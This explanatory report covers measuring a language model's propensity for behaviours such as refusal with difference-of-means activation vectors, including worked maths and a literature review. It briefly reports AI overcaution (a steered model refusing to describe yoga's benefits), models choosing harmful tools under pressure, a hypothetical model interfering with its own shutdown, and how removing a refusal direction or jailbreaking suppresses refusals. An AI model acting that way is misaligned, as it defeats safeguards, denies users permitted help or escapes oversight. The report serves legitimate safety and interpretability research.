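# Measuring a language model's propensity for a behaviour with difference-of-means vectors, and testing the measure by resampling

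## What is a model's propensity for a behaviour?

A language model's propensity for a behaviour is the probability that the model shows that behaviour when it continues a given text. The behaviour can be anything a reader could recognise in the output, such as refusing a request or flattering the user. Models produce text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer the same request in another. The direct way to measure a propensity is therefore to run the model many times on the same text and count how often the behaviour appears. A possible measure that takes much less computation is a single number calculated from the model's internal activity. The calculation uses a difference-of-means vector, which is a direction in that activity associated with the behaviour.

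### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

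Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's list separately. Both add their output to the list they received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. In this report, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. Attention can't bring in information from later tokens, so only the activation at the last token can draw on the entire text so far, which makes it a natural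 place to look for signs of what comes next.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose only two tokens have any real chance of opening a response, "Sorry" with a logit of 2.00 and "Sure" with a logit of 1.15. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30.

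Temperature is a setting that divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5 the gap between the logits doubles and "Sorry" rises to 0.85, while at 2 the gap halves and "Sorry" falls to 0.60. At temperature 0 the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time. (Other settings, such as a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens, change the probabilities too.)

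Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They sample its tokens the same way as any others, so a chance difference early in the reasoning can change the answer.

### The definition

Suppose an experimenter asks a model ten times, with the same settings, for a long passage from a novel still in copyright. The model refuses seven times and writes the passage three times. Its estimated propensity to refuse this request is 0.7, though ten samples give only a rough estimate.

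Call the text that the model continues from the prefix, and write it $x$. It contains the prompt and whatever part of the response already exists. Let $B(y)$ be 1 if the continuation $y$ shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Then the propensity is

$$p(B \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,B(y),$$

the total probability of all the continuations that count as the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the same quantity for a complete prompt and call it the elicitation probability. Nobody can compute the sum directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible continuations of only twenty tokens.

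The formula leaves two things implicit, and both have to stay fixed for the number to mean anything. One is the sampling settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models of modest size, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of the requests received different verdicts from one seed to another at temperature 0, and 23.6% did at temperature 1. (At temperature 0 there should be no variation at all. Larsen attributes the remainder to rounding differences in the hardware and to noise in the judging.)

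A measured propensity also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides what counts as the behaviour. Larsen had two language models label twenty responses by Llama 3.1 8B to each request as refusals, partial answers or full compliance. One judge gave mixed verdicts on 32% of the requests, and the other on 27.3%. The definition of the behaviour can matter more than the choice of judge. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers, so its refusal rate is 0.50 if only outright refusals count and 0.85 if partial answers count as well. Neither figure is strictly a propensity, because the twenty samples mix four temperatures.

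Propensities between 0 and 1 are common. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models on six behaviours. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts led to some responses with the behaviour and some without it.

A propensity also changes as the response grows, because every new token makes a new prefix. In the copyright example, it may be 0.7 before the first word and close to 1 after "I'm sorry, but I can't". Less obvious differences in wording can also shift it. Kortukov and colleagues show two responses to one prompt whose reasoning began with "Okay, so I need to" and "Alright, so I need to". The model went on to comply in 7 of 10 continuations from the first opening and 4 of 10 from the second. With so few continuations,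 the gap could be due to chance, but the example illustrates that a propensity belongs to a particular text, down to its exact wording.

### Single prompts, averages and dispositions

Researchers also use "propensity" to mean an average over many prompts or a lasting trait of the model. A method that measures one of these may not measure another.

An average propensity is the mean of $p(B \mid x)$ over a set of prompts, so it doesn't show how the propensity varies between prompts. A refusal rate of 0.7 over ten prompts could mean that the model refuses each prompt 70% of the time, or that it always refuses seven and never refuses the other three. An internal score that separated the seven from the three would appear to measure propensity very well in the second case. In the first case all ten prompts have the same propensity, so there would be no difference for a score to detect.

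The average depends on the choice of prompts as much as on the model, so the same model can have different correct averages. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that could do the same job, and measured how often the models chose the harmful one under pressures such as a deadline. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%. Its score rose to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but left their functions and the explicit warnings about them unchanged.

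A disposition is supposed to be steadier than a summary rate, which depends on the benchmark's mix of situations. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and models a propensity as a position on a scale, for instance from reckless to paralysed by risk. Each test question has a band of positions from which a model is likely to answer well. A model's estimated position is the one that best explains its pattern of successes and failures. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the fitting, although the experimenters had used prompts to push the models towards one end of the scale or the other.

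The rate of a behaviour may not be enough to identify the disposition behind it. In *Propensity Inference*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have little tendency towards self-preservation, or little tendency to interfere with any process that humans have set up. Both explanations fit the low rate, but they predict different behaviour when something other than a shutdown threatens the model. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore study how rates change when they alter one feature of the situation at a time.

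From here on, "propensity" without qualification means $p(B \mid x)$, the probability of behaviour $B$ given a single prefix $x$. It is the narrowest of the three quantities, and the only one an experimenter can estimate just by running the model repeatedly from the same prefix.

None of these quantities is a capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) explains a capability roughly as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. The model in the copyright example can evidently reproduce the passage, since it did so three times. If further training raised its refusal rate to 0.99, it might well keep this ability, and a user who asked a few hundred times would probably get the passage.

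### The logit difference

For multiple-choice questions there is an older shortcut that needs no sampling. The experimenter offers two options, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour, and reads the logits of the two letters at the point where the answer should come. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, define the logit-difference propensity as

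$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ the other letter. If those two tokens are the only possible ones and the temperature is 1, softmax reduces to $p = 1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Logit difference $m$ | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2.20 | 0.90 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 |

A larger difference always means a larger probability, so both measures rank questions in the same order. Tan and colleagues prefer the difference because it is likely to be more nearly linear in the model's activations. It also equals the log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, which is a more sensible measure of changes near 0 and 1 than the probability itself. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that going from 1% to 2% and going from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, although the second change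 is seventeen times as large in percentage points.

The logit difference can be misleading when the model is free to write something other than the two letters. Suppose it gives "A" a probability of 0.07, "B" 0.03, and the remaining 0.90 to words such as "Sure" or "I". The logit difference is still 0.85 and still converts to 0.7, but it now describes only a tenth of the responses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the letter with the highest first-token probability against the answer the model went on to write, on 414 opinion questions. For Llama2-7b-Chat the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because the model often declined to answer. For the 70-billion-parameter version the figure was 13.3%. Newer models may keep to the format better, but their first token still need not be the answer.

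The shortcut does not work for free-form text, because no pair of tokens stands for refusing and complying. A refusal can begin with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or a polite paragraph about copyright law. Scoring one complete sentence does not solve this because, as Jones and colleagues note, the score does not count another sentence that gives the same instructions in a different order.

A chain of thought causes a further difficulty, even when the final answer is a single letter. Before the reasoning starts, the next token is not an answer, and after it ends, the logits reflect only that one chain of thought. In the copyright example, seven chains of thought might lead firmly to refusal and three to compliance. The logit difference at the end of any one of them might be +5 or −5, but it would never be the 0.85 that corresponds to a propensity of 0.7, because that number describes the prompt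 and averages over the reasoning in all the samples.

### Why look for an internal measure?

The remaining method is repeated sampling, which works for any behaviour that someone can judge but takes a lot of compute. In what they call a smaller-scale experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 responses for each of 10,000 prompts, a million in all, and up to 500 per prompt for subjects where too few prompts had produced the behaviour even once. Measuring how a propensity changes during a response takes many more samples per prompt. Kortukov and colleagues drew ten continuations after every sentence of each of ten responses to a prompt, which comes to 5,000 continuations per prompt if each response has fifty sentences. They conclude that one cannot rely on this procedure to control a model in deployment.

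The problem is worse for rare behaviours, which include many that safety researchers most want to know about. If a model does something once in 1,000 responses, about nine in ten batches of 100 responses will contain no instance of it. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no cases of the behaviour they wanted to study in their first test environments, and had to modify the environments to elicit it. Their final data set has over 600,000 samples.

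In ordinary use, we see only one sample. Someone who reads a transcript in which the model reproduced the copyrighted passage cannot tell whether it does so 30% or 99% of the time. An activation recorded during the conversation might carry that information, since the model computes its probabilities from its activations.

It is less clear whether anyone can extract it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judged in March 2026 that practically all useful safety assessments were still behavioural, because researchers did not understand the insides of models well enough to use them for rigorous safety evaluations. A difference-of-means vector requires rather little of this understanding. It is computed from example texts with and without the behaviour, and the score is the projection of an activation onto the vector, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has processed the prefix. The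 remaining question is whether one projection can replace many samples.

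## How is a difference-of-means vector built and turned into a score?

Computing a difference-of-means vector takes a few lines of arithmetic. Choosing the example texts, the token and the layer is harder, and these choices determine what the vector measures.

### The recipe

The experimenter runs the model on every example and records one activation from each, always at the same layer and the same kind of token. Write $\mu_+$ for the average activation of the examples with the behaviour and $\mu_-$ for the average of those without it. The difference-of-means vector is

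$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

A difference-of-means vector has as many entries as an activation. When the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same vector.

To score a new activation $a$, the experimenter takes the midpoint of the two averages, $m = (\mu_+ + \mu_-)/2$, and computes

$$s(a) = \frac{(a-m)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $\lVert v\rVert$ is the length of $v$. The result is a distance from the midpoint along the line through the two averages, and it is positive on the side of the examples with the behaviour.

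Suppose activations had only two entries. Two examples with the behaviour give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two without it give (1, 0) and (1, 2). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so the vector is (3, 0), its length is 3 and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new activation (3.5, 4) differs from the midpoint by (1, 3). The dot product of (1, 3) and (3, 0) is 3, and dividing by the length gives a score of 1.0. The two averages score 1.5 and −1.5, so along the vector's direction the new activation lies two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to the average with the behaviour.

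The second entry of the new activation, 4, is well outside the range of the examples but does not affect the score. This activation is farther from both averages than they are from each other. A projection score therefore can't be used to detect that a text is unlike anything in the example set.

Researchers use several scales. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) places the two averages at −1 and +1, which is equivalent to dividing $s$ by half the length of $v$. The activation above then scores 0.67. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of activation and vector by both their lengths and leaves out the midpoint. In the two-entry example, the activation (1, 0), from a text without the behaviour, would have a cosine similarity of 1, the highest possible value,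 while (5, 1), from a text with the behaviour, would have only 0.98. Real activations have thousands of entries and are unlikely to give such an extreme result, but a cosine similarity of zero still does not mark the point halfway between the groups.

The lack of a reference point is also a problem for steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues that adding a fixed multiple of $v$ does not determine how the model ends up behaving, because the result also depends on how much of the behaviour was already present.

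A few hundred examples are usually enough for a stable vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis with almost the same title as the paper by Braun and colleagues, tested this on multiple-choice questions about 36 behaviours. For most behaviours, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs brought it above 0.95. These similarities are slightly inflated because the smaller sets were drawn from the same 500 pairs. A stable vector can still be wrong, because if the two sets of texts differ in something besides the behaviour, more examples only make the estimate of that unwanted difference more precise.

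### History: 2023 and 2024

Four papers established the method, on models that are now old. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the result while a model was writing. This changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

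In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 models many simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They subtracted the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones. In the larger models, projecting activations onto this vector classified new statements about as accurately as logistic regression, which fits its weights to the labels. They also steered the models by adding the vector to their activations. In seven of eight conditions, this was the most effective of the methods they compared at making a model treat false statements as true.

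*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023, often cited as Rimsky and colleagues) built steering vectors by averaging the differences in activations between hundreds of pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. It did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction from the activations of 13 chat models largely stopped them refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous.

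Three of the four papers were mainly about changing behaviour. None of them compared a projection score with the rate of the behaviour in repeated samples from the same prefix.

### What the contrast puts into the vector

Averaging removes whatever varies at random within each group. It does not remove anything that differs on average between the groups. Suppose a model represents each feature $k$ of a text, such as its topic or its length, by adding a direction $d_k$ with strength $f_k$. Then

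$$v = \sum_k \left(\bar f_k^{\,+} - \bar f_k^{\,-}\right) d_k,$$

where the bars are averages over the examples with and without the behaviour. Every feature enters the vector in proportion to the gap between its two averages.

A small change to the earlier example shows how much this can matter. In the new version, the second entry tracks prompt length, and the examples without the behaviour have shorter prompts, with activations (1, −3) and (1, −1). The vector becomes (3, 3) and the midpoint (2.5, −0.5). The same new activation, (3.5, 4), now scores 3.9 instead of 1.0, mostly because its prompt is long.

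Panickssery and colleagues tried to avoid such gaps by using pairs of texts that differ only in the last token. Both texts contain the same question with the same two options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other ends with the other letter. Whatever the question contributes therefore cancels in the subtraction. The effect of the letters cancels only if each is the positive answer about equally often. If "A" were always the sycophantic answer, the vector would contain the whole difference between having written "A" and having written "B". Even balanced data does not remove the problem, since Tan and colleagues found that a model's preference for one letter could account for a good part of how well steering worked on a given question.

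Answer letters have another drawback for measuring propensity, because the experimenter picks them and not the model. Panickssery and colleagues report that a model usually goes on to justify whichever letter ends its prompt, even if that letter stands for a sycophantic answer the model would normally reject. The vector therefore seems to contain the effects of an answer already in the prompt as well as the letter itself, but the labels don't reflect the model's inclination to give that answer.

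To avoid forcing answers, the experimenter can give the model two copies of each question, one preceded by an instruction to show the behaviour and the other by an instruction to avoid it, and record the activation before the model answers. Persona vectors, which concern character traits, are built from opposed system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation). The two groups of prompts differ in their instructions, so the vector may capture the request for the behaviour. Sycophancy in ordinary use arises without such a request, so the vector could miss it.

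Braun and colleagues built vectors for 36 behaviours in seven ways, using the same questions each time but varying whether the contrast used instructions, forced answers and worked examples. The seven types of vector steered about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular. At most a few of these directions can be *the* direction of the behaviour, and two vectors for the same behaviour can rank the same prompts quite differently.

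Arditi and colleagues built a refusal vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, so the labels described the requests and the examples contained no refusals. This is a reasonable shortcut when a model refuses nearly all harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, as theirs did, but it doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes experiments in which Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for the two. After a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, the model could still represent a request as harmful without refusing it. A score that tracked harmfulness would then stay high even though the propensity to refuse had fallen sharply.

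A vector can also capture only part of a behaviour. Models refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse requests that are unclear or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) built separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they point in distinct directions. Refusals based on safety and content policy were more like each other than like refusals based on missing abilities or unclear requests, so a vector built from harmful requests may measure the other kinds poorly.

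The remaining option is to let the model respond and sort the examples by what it did. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* did this with requests from BeaverTails, a safety data set, and subtracted the average for the requests that the model did not refuse from the average for those it refused. The labels now come from the behaviour itself. One response per prompt is a noisy label, since a prompt with a propensity of 0.7 lands in the wrong group three times in ten, but with enough prompts the noise averages out. If $p$ is the propensity of each prompt, $\bar p$ its average over the prompts and $a$ the activation at the end of the prompt, the vector approaches

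$$v = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p, a)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

so each entry reflects how strongly that part of the activation rises and falls with propensity across the prompts.

This contrast is the closest of the four to the quantity of interest, but the vector also includes anything else that correlates with propensity in the chosen prompts. If the model mostly refuses requests about weapons and answers those about medicine, the vector will contain the difference between weapons and medicine. Comparing refusals and answers to the *same* prompt avoids this, but the experimenter then has to record activations after the responses diverge. At the last prompt token, the model computes the same activation whatever it goes on to write, so the vector would be exactly zero. Once the responses have diverged, some of the difference between the groups comes from text the model has already written.

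### Which token to record

The last token of the prompt is a common choice because only that token can draw on the whole prompt. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this reason for recording it. In a chat model, the last token is usually part of a fixed template that follows the user's request and marks the start of the model's turn. Arditi and colleagues looked only at these template tokens, reasoning that they show how the model formulates its response. The best position varies between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

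The activations at a token also encode the token itself, which can obscure other information. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word of each statement, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that all statements ending in "China" fell in one cluster, whether true or false. They recorded activations at the full stop instead. They had earlier swapped single activations between a true and a false statement and found that those at the full stop affected whether the model called the statement true.

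Contrasts with forced answers have to use activations at the answer token, since the two texts in a pair are identical before it. At that token, the model is no longer choosing between "A" and "B" but predicting the next token, which in the format of Panickssery and colleagues is most likely a closing bracket. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors from answer tokens and from last prompt tokens have so little in common partly because producing an answer takes different computations from producing the token after it.

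Averaging activations over a whole response suits behaviours such as flattery that no single token shows, and it smooths out the peculiarities of individual words. But the average can only be computed after the response is written, so it describes what the model has done. An experimenter can apply a vector built this way at the end of a prompt, but the midpoint may be in the wrong place. Activations in the middle of a response differ from those at the end of a prompt for many reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

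Taking the score at the last prompt token is useful for forecasting because the model has not yet written any of its response, so the score cannot simply reflect the behaviour in that response.

### Which layer to record

Early layers mostly carry surface features of the text. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate "A" from "B" in the activations from answer letters, but they could separate answers that showed the behaviour from the others only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32 layers, the two kinds of answer were not visibly separated at layer 9 but were clearly separated at layer 10.

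Researchers typically try all the remaining layers and keep the one where steering works best. For Panickssery and colleagues, this was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Arditi and colleagues searched over layers and template tokens together. They kept the vector that was best at suppressing refusal when removed and causing it when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

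The best layer for steering need not be the best for measurement. A vector from layer 13 lost much of its steering effect when Panickssery and colleagues applied it from about layer 17 onwards, possibly because the model had already used the information by then. The information might still be measurable there by projection. Anyone measuring propensity should therefore choose the layer by how well the score predicts behaviour, and then check the choice on new prompts. The check matters because 32 layers and five template tokens give 160 candidate vectors, and the one that scores best on a small set of prompts will seem to predict behaviour better than it does.

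Raw scores from different layers are not comparable, because activation vectors get longer in later layers. Braun and colleagues' scale largely corrects for this by setting the two groups' average scores to −1 and +1.

### Detecting a concept and forecasting an action

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in 2025, is the best-known comparison of difference-of-means vectors with other methods. It covers 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the detection half, each method scores texts that do or don't contain a concept. The measure is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Difference-of-means vectors averaged about 0.94, among the best results. In the steering half, each method is used to add a concept to the model's answers. A judge model then rates from 0 to 2 how far the answers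 contain the concept, follow the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, while difference-of-means vectors scored about 0.24.

AxBench became known mainly for showing that sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to split activations into many separate features, performed poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly overturned that result in *Steering LLMs?*. With a supervised procedure for selecting and labelling the features, sparse autoencoders steered nearly as well as the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Their argument concerns steering with autoencoders and does not affect the detection result for difference-of-means vectors.

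That result may not carry over to measuring propensity, because the texts in the detection test already contain the concept or lack it. Scoring well on them requires a detection feature, which is an internal signal that something is present in the text so far. Measuring propensity requires a prediction feature, which is a signal of how likely the behaviour is in text that has not been written yet.

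Words in a response can have a positive component along a behaviour's vector even when the model chooses against that behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether it would rather have a small cake now or a larger one later, and compared each token of its response with their vector for short-sighted choices. The model chose the larger cake. While explaining why it preferred to wait, it wrote "just a small one now", and those words had a positive component along the vector.

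A request to translate the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" into French would test a refusal vector in the same way. The prompt contains a refusal, so a good detector should give it a high score, but the model will almost certainly comply. In the earlier copyright example, the end of the prompt contains no refusal, but the propensity to refuse is 0.7. Once the model has written "I'm sorry, but I can't", a detection feature and a prediction feature would both be high, so the score at that point can't be used to distinguish them. An experimenter instead needs prefixes in which the behaviour has not yet appeared and whose propensities are known to differ.

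## Why should the score follow the probability of the behaviour?

A textbook argument connects the projection score, which is a distance in activation space, to the propensity, which is a probability. If the activations of the two groups of examples follow bell curves of the same shape, the log-odds of the behaviour are a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so a single projection can contain all the relevant information. However, the difference-of-means vector usually does not give the correct weights.

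### The Gaussian argument

Suppose the activations of the examples with the behaviour have a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, centred on $\mu_+$, and those of the other examples have one centred on $\mu_-$. Suppose also that both distributions have the same covariance matrix $S$, which lists how much each entry varies and how closely each pair of entries varies together. The two groups then form clouds of points with the same shape in different places.

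By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that a new activation $a$ comes from an example with the behaviour are

$$\log\frac{P(B\mid a)}{1-P(B\mid a)} = \log\frac{f_+(a)}{f_-(a)} + \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p},$$

where $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the two bell curves and $\bar p$ is the share of examples with the behaviour. The logarithm of a Gaussian curve is $-\tfrac12(a-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(a-\mu)$ plus a constant. Multiplying this out gives the term $a^\top S^{-1}a$ for both groups, so it cancels in the subtraction. What remains is linear in $a$:

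$$\log\frac{P(B\mid a)}{1-P(B\mid a)} = w\cdot(a-m) + \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}, \qquad w = S^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

As before, $m$ is the midpoint of the two means. If the groups had different covariance matrices, the squared terms would not cancel, and in general no single projection would be enough.

Statisticians call $w$ the linear discriminant. It ranks activations in the same order as the difference-of-means vector $v$ only if the two point the same way, which requires $v$ to be an eigenvector of $S$ (multiplying $v$ by $S$ changes its length but not its direction). The simplest case, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* singles out, is noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Then $w = v/\sigma^2$, and the log-odds are just a rescaled and shifted projection score:

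$$\log\frac{P(B\mid a)}{1-P(B\mid a)} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\sigma^2}\,s(a) + \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}.$$

In the two-entry example of the last section, $v$ had length 3 and the new activation scored 1.0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction, this score adds $3/2.25 = 1.33$ to the log-odds. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.79 if half of all examples show it. If only one in ten does, the last term is −2.20 and the same score gives a probability of 0.30. So even under ideal conditions, the score ranks prompts, but converting it to a probability requires a base rate and a scale.

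The probability in these formulas is the probability of whatever the labels record, so it is a propensity only if the labels come from the model's own responses.

### When the noise is unequal

If the difference of means is $v = (1, 1)$ and the two entries vary independently, with variances 4 and 0.25, the plain vector still weights both entries equally. The corrected weights are $S^{-1}v = (0.25, 4)$, so the second entry, which varies less, gets sixteen times as much weight as the first.

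D-prime measures how well each direction separates the groups. It is the distance between the groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a group. For a direction $u$,

$$d' = \frac{u\cdot v}{\sqrt{u^\top S u}}.$$

| Direction | Distance between mean scores | Standard deviation | d-prime | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference (1, 1) | 2.00 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
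| Corrected (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 0.93 |

AxBench used the ROC area, which is the probability that a random example with the behaviour scores higher than a random one without it. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. For bell curves, d-prime determines this area. The difference between two random scores, one from each group, averages $d'$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the area is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value.

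The plain vector can also rank individual prompts in the wrong order. For example, if two prompts have activations that differ from the midpoint by (3, 0) and (0, 1), their projection scores are 2.12 and 0.71, so the first prompt looks much more likely to lead to the behaviour. With a base rate of one half, their true log-odds are 0.75 and 4, or probabilities of 0.68 and 0.98.

When noise is correlated across entries, the best weights can be large even for entries that carry no information about the behaviour. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best weight for the second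 sensor is −1 even though it records none of the signal. In a language model, an entry that tracks prompt length might help in the same way if length also affects the entries that track refusal.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish an activation pattern, which describes how a signal appears in the data, from a filter, which extracts the signal. The difference of means is a pattern, and the linear discriminant is a filter. Projecting an activation onto the difference of means uses a pattern as a filter, which works well only if the noise doesn't interfere with the projection.

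In real language models it often is not. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the plain difference with corrected directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It used positive and negative Yelp reviews, and true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On texts not used for fitting, the plain difference had ROC areas between 0.60 and 0.89, depending on the model and the concept, while corrected directions reached 0.96 to 0.98. If the scores follow bell curves, the plain difference had a d-prime between 0.4 and 1.7, and the corrected directions had one between 2.5 and 2.9.

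Sadeghi and Becker could not compute $S^{-1}$ directly. For activations with 4,096 entries, $S$ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and an estimate from fewer examples than entries has no inverse. They therefore used

$$w_\lambda \propto (S+\lambda I)^{-1}v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ applies most of the correction and a very large one gives back the plain difference. Reading worked best when $\lambda$ was close to the average variance per entry. The directions at that end of the range had cosine similarities of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the plain difference. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a regime in which the two directions are strongly correlated, but these models were evidently not in it.

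There is still a case for the plain vector, because the correction depends on the noise, which may change from one set of texts to another. Haufe and colleagues often saw considerably different filters in recordings from the same person in the same session, while the patterns stayed fairly stable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote in a post on difference-in-means that both its own work and that of Marks and Tegmark had found the plain difference unusually robust for reading concepts when the texts changed, though it had no theoretical explanation for this. Sadeghi and Becker built and tested each direction on the same data set, which favours the correction, so their comparison does not show whether the correction still helps when the texts change.

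As a compromise, Haufe and colleagues suggest keeping the pattern and recomputing the filter from the covariance of the new data. For a language model, this would require only unlabelled activations from the new prompts. It would fail if the behaviour had a different pattern in those activations.

### Sorting examples by what the model did

The second part of the theory needs no assumption about bell curves. If we sort examples into groups by sampled outcome, the difference of means approaches the covariance between activation and propensity, divided by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The last section stated this result, which has a short proof.

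Let $Z$ be 1 if the sampled response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Only examples with the behaviour contribute to the average of $aZ$, so that average is $\bar p\,\mu_+$. The covariance of $a$ and $Z$ is therefore

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,Z) = \bar p\,\mu_+ - \bar p\,\mathbb{E}[a].$$

The overall mean activation, $\mathbb{E}[a]$, is $\bar p\,\mu_+ + (1-\bar p)\,\mu_-$. Substituting this gives

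$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,Z) = \bar p\,(1-\bar p)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

EleutherAI proves this much in a post about erasing concepts from activations. Propensity enters through one more step. For a given prefix, the activation at its last token is fixed, and $Z$ is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability $p$. Averaging over the tosses replaces $Z$ by $p$ and leaves the covariance unchanged, so

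$$v = \mu_+-\mu_- = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(a,p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

We can check the formula with two equally common prompts. The first has propensity 0.3 and an activation of 1 (a single number, for simplicity), and the second has propensity 0.7 and an activation of 2, so the average rate is 0.5. Of the responses with the behaviour, 30% come from the first prompt and 70% from the second, so the mean activation for these responses is 1.7. The mean for the responses without it is 1.3, and the difference is 0.4. The covariance of activation and propensity is 0.1, and dividing it by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 also gives 0.4.

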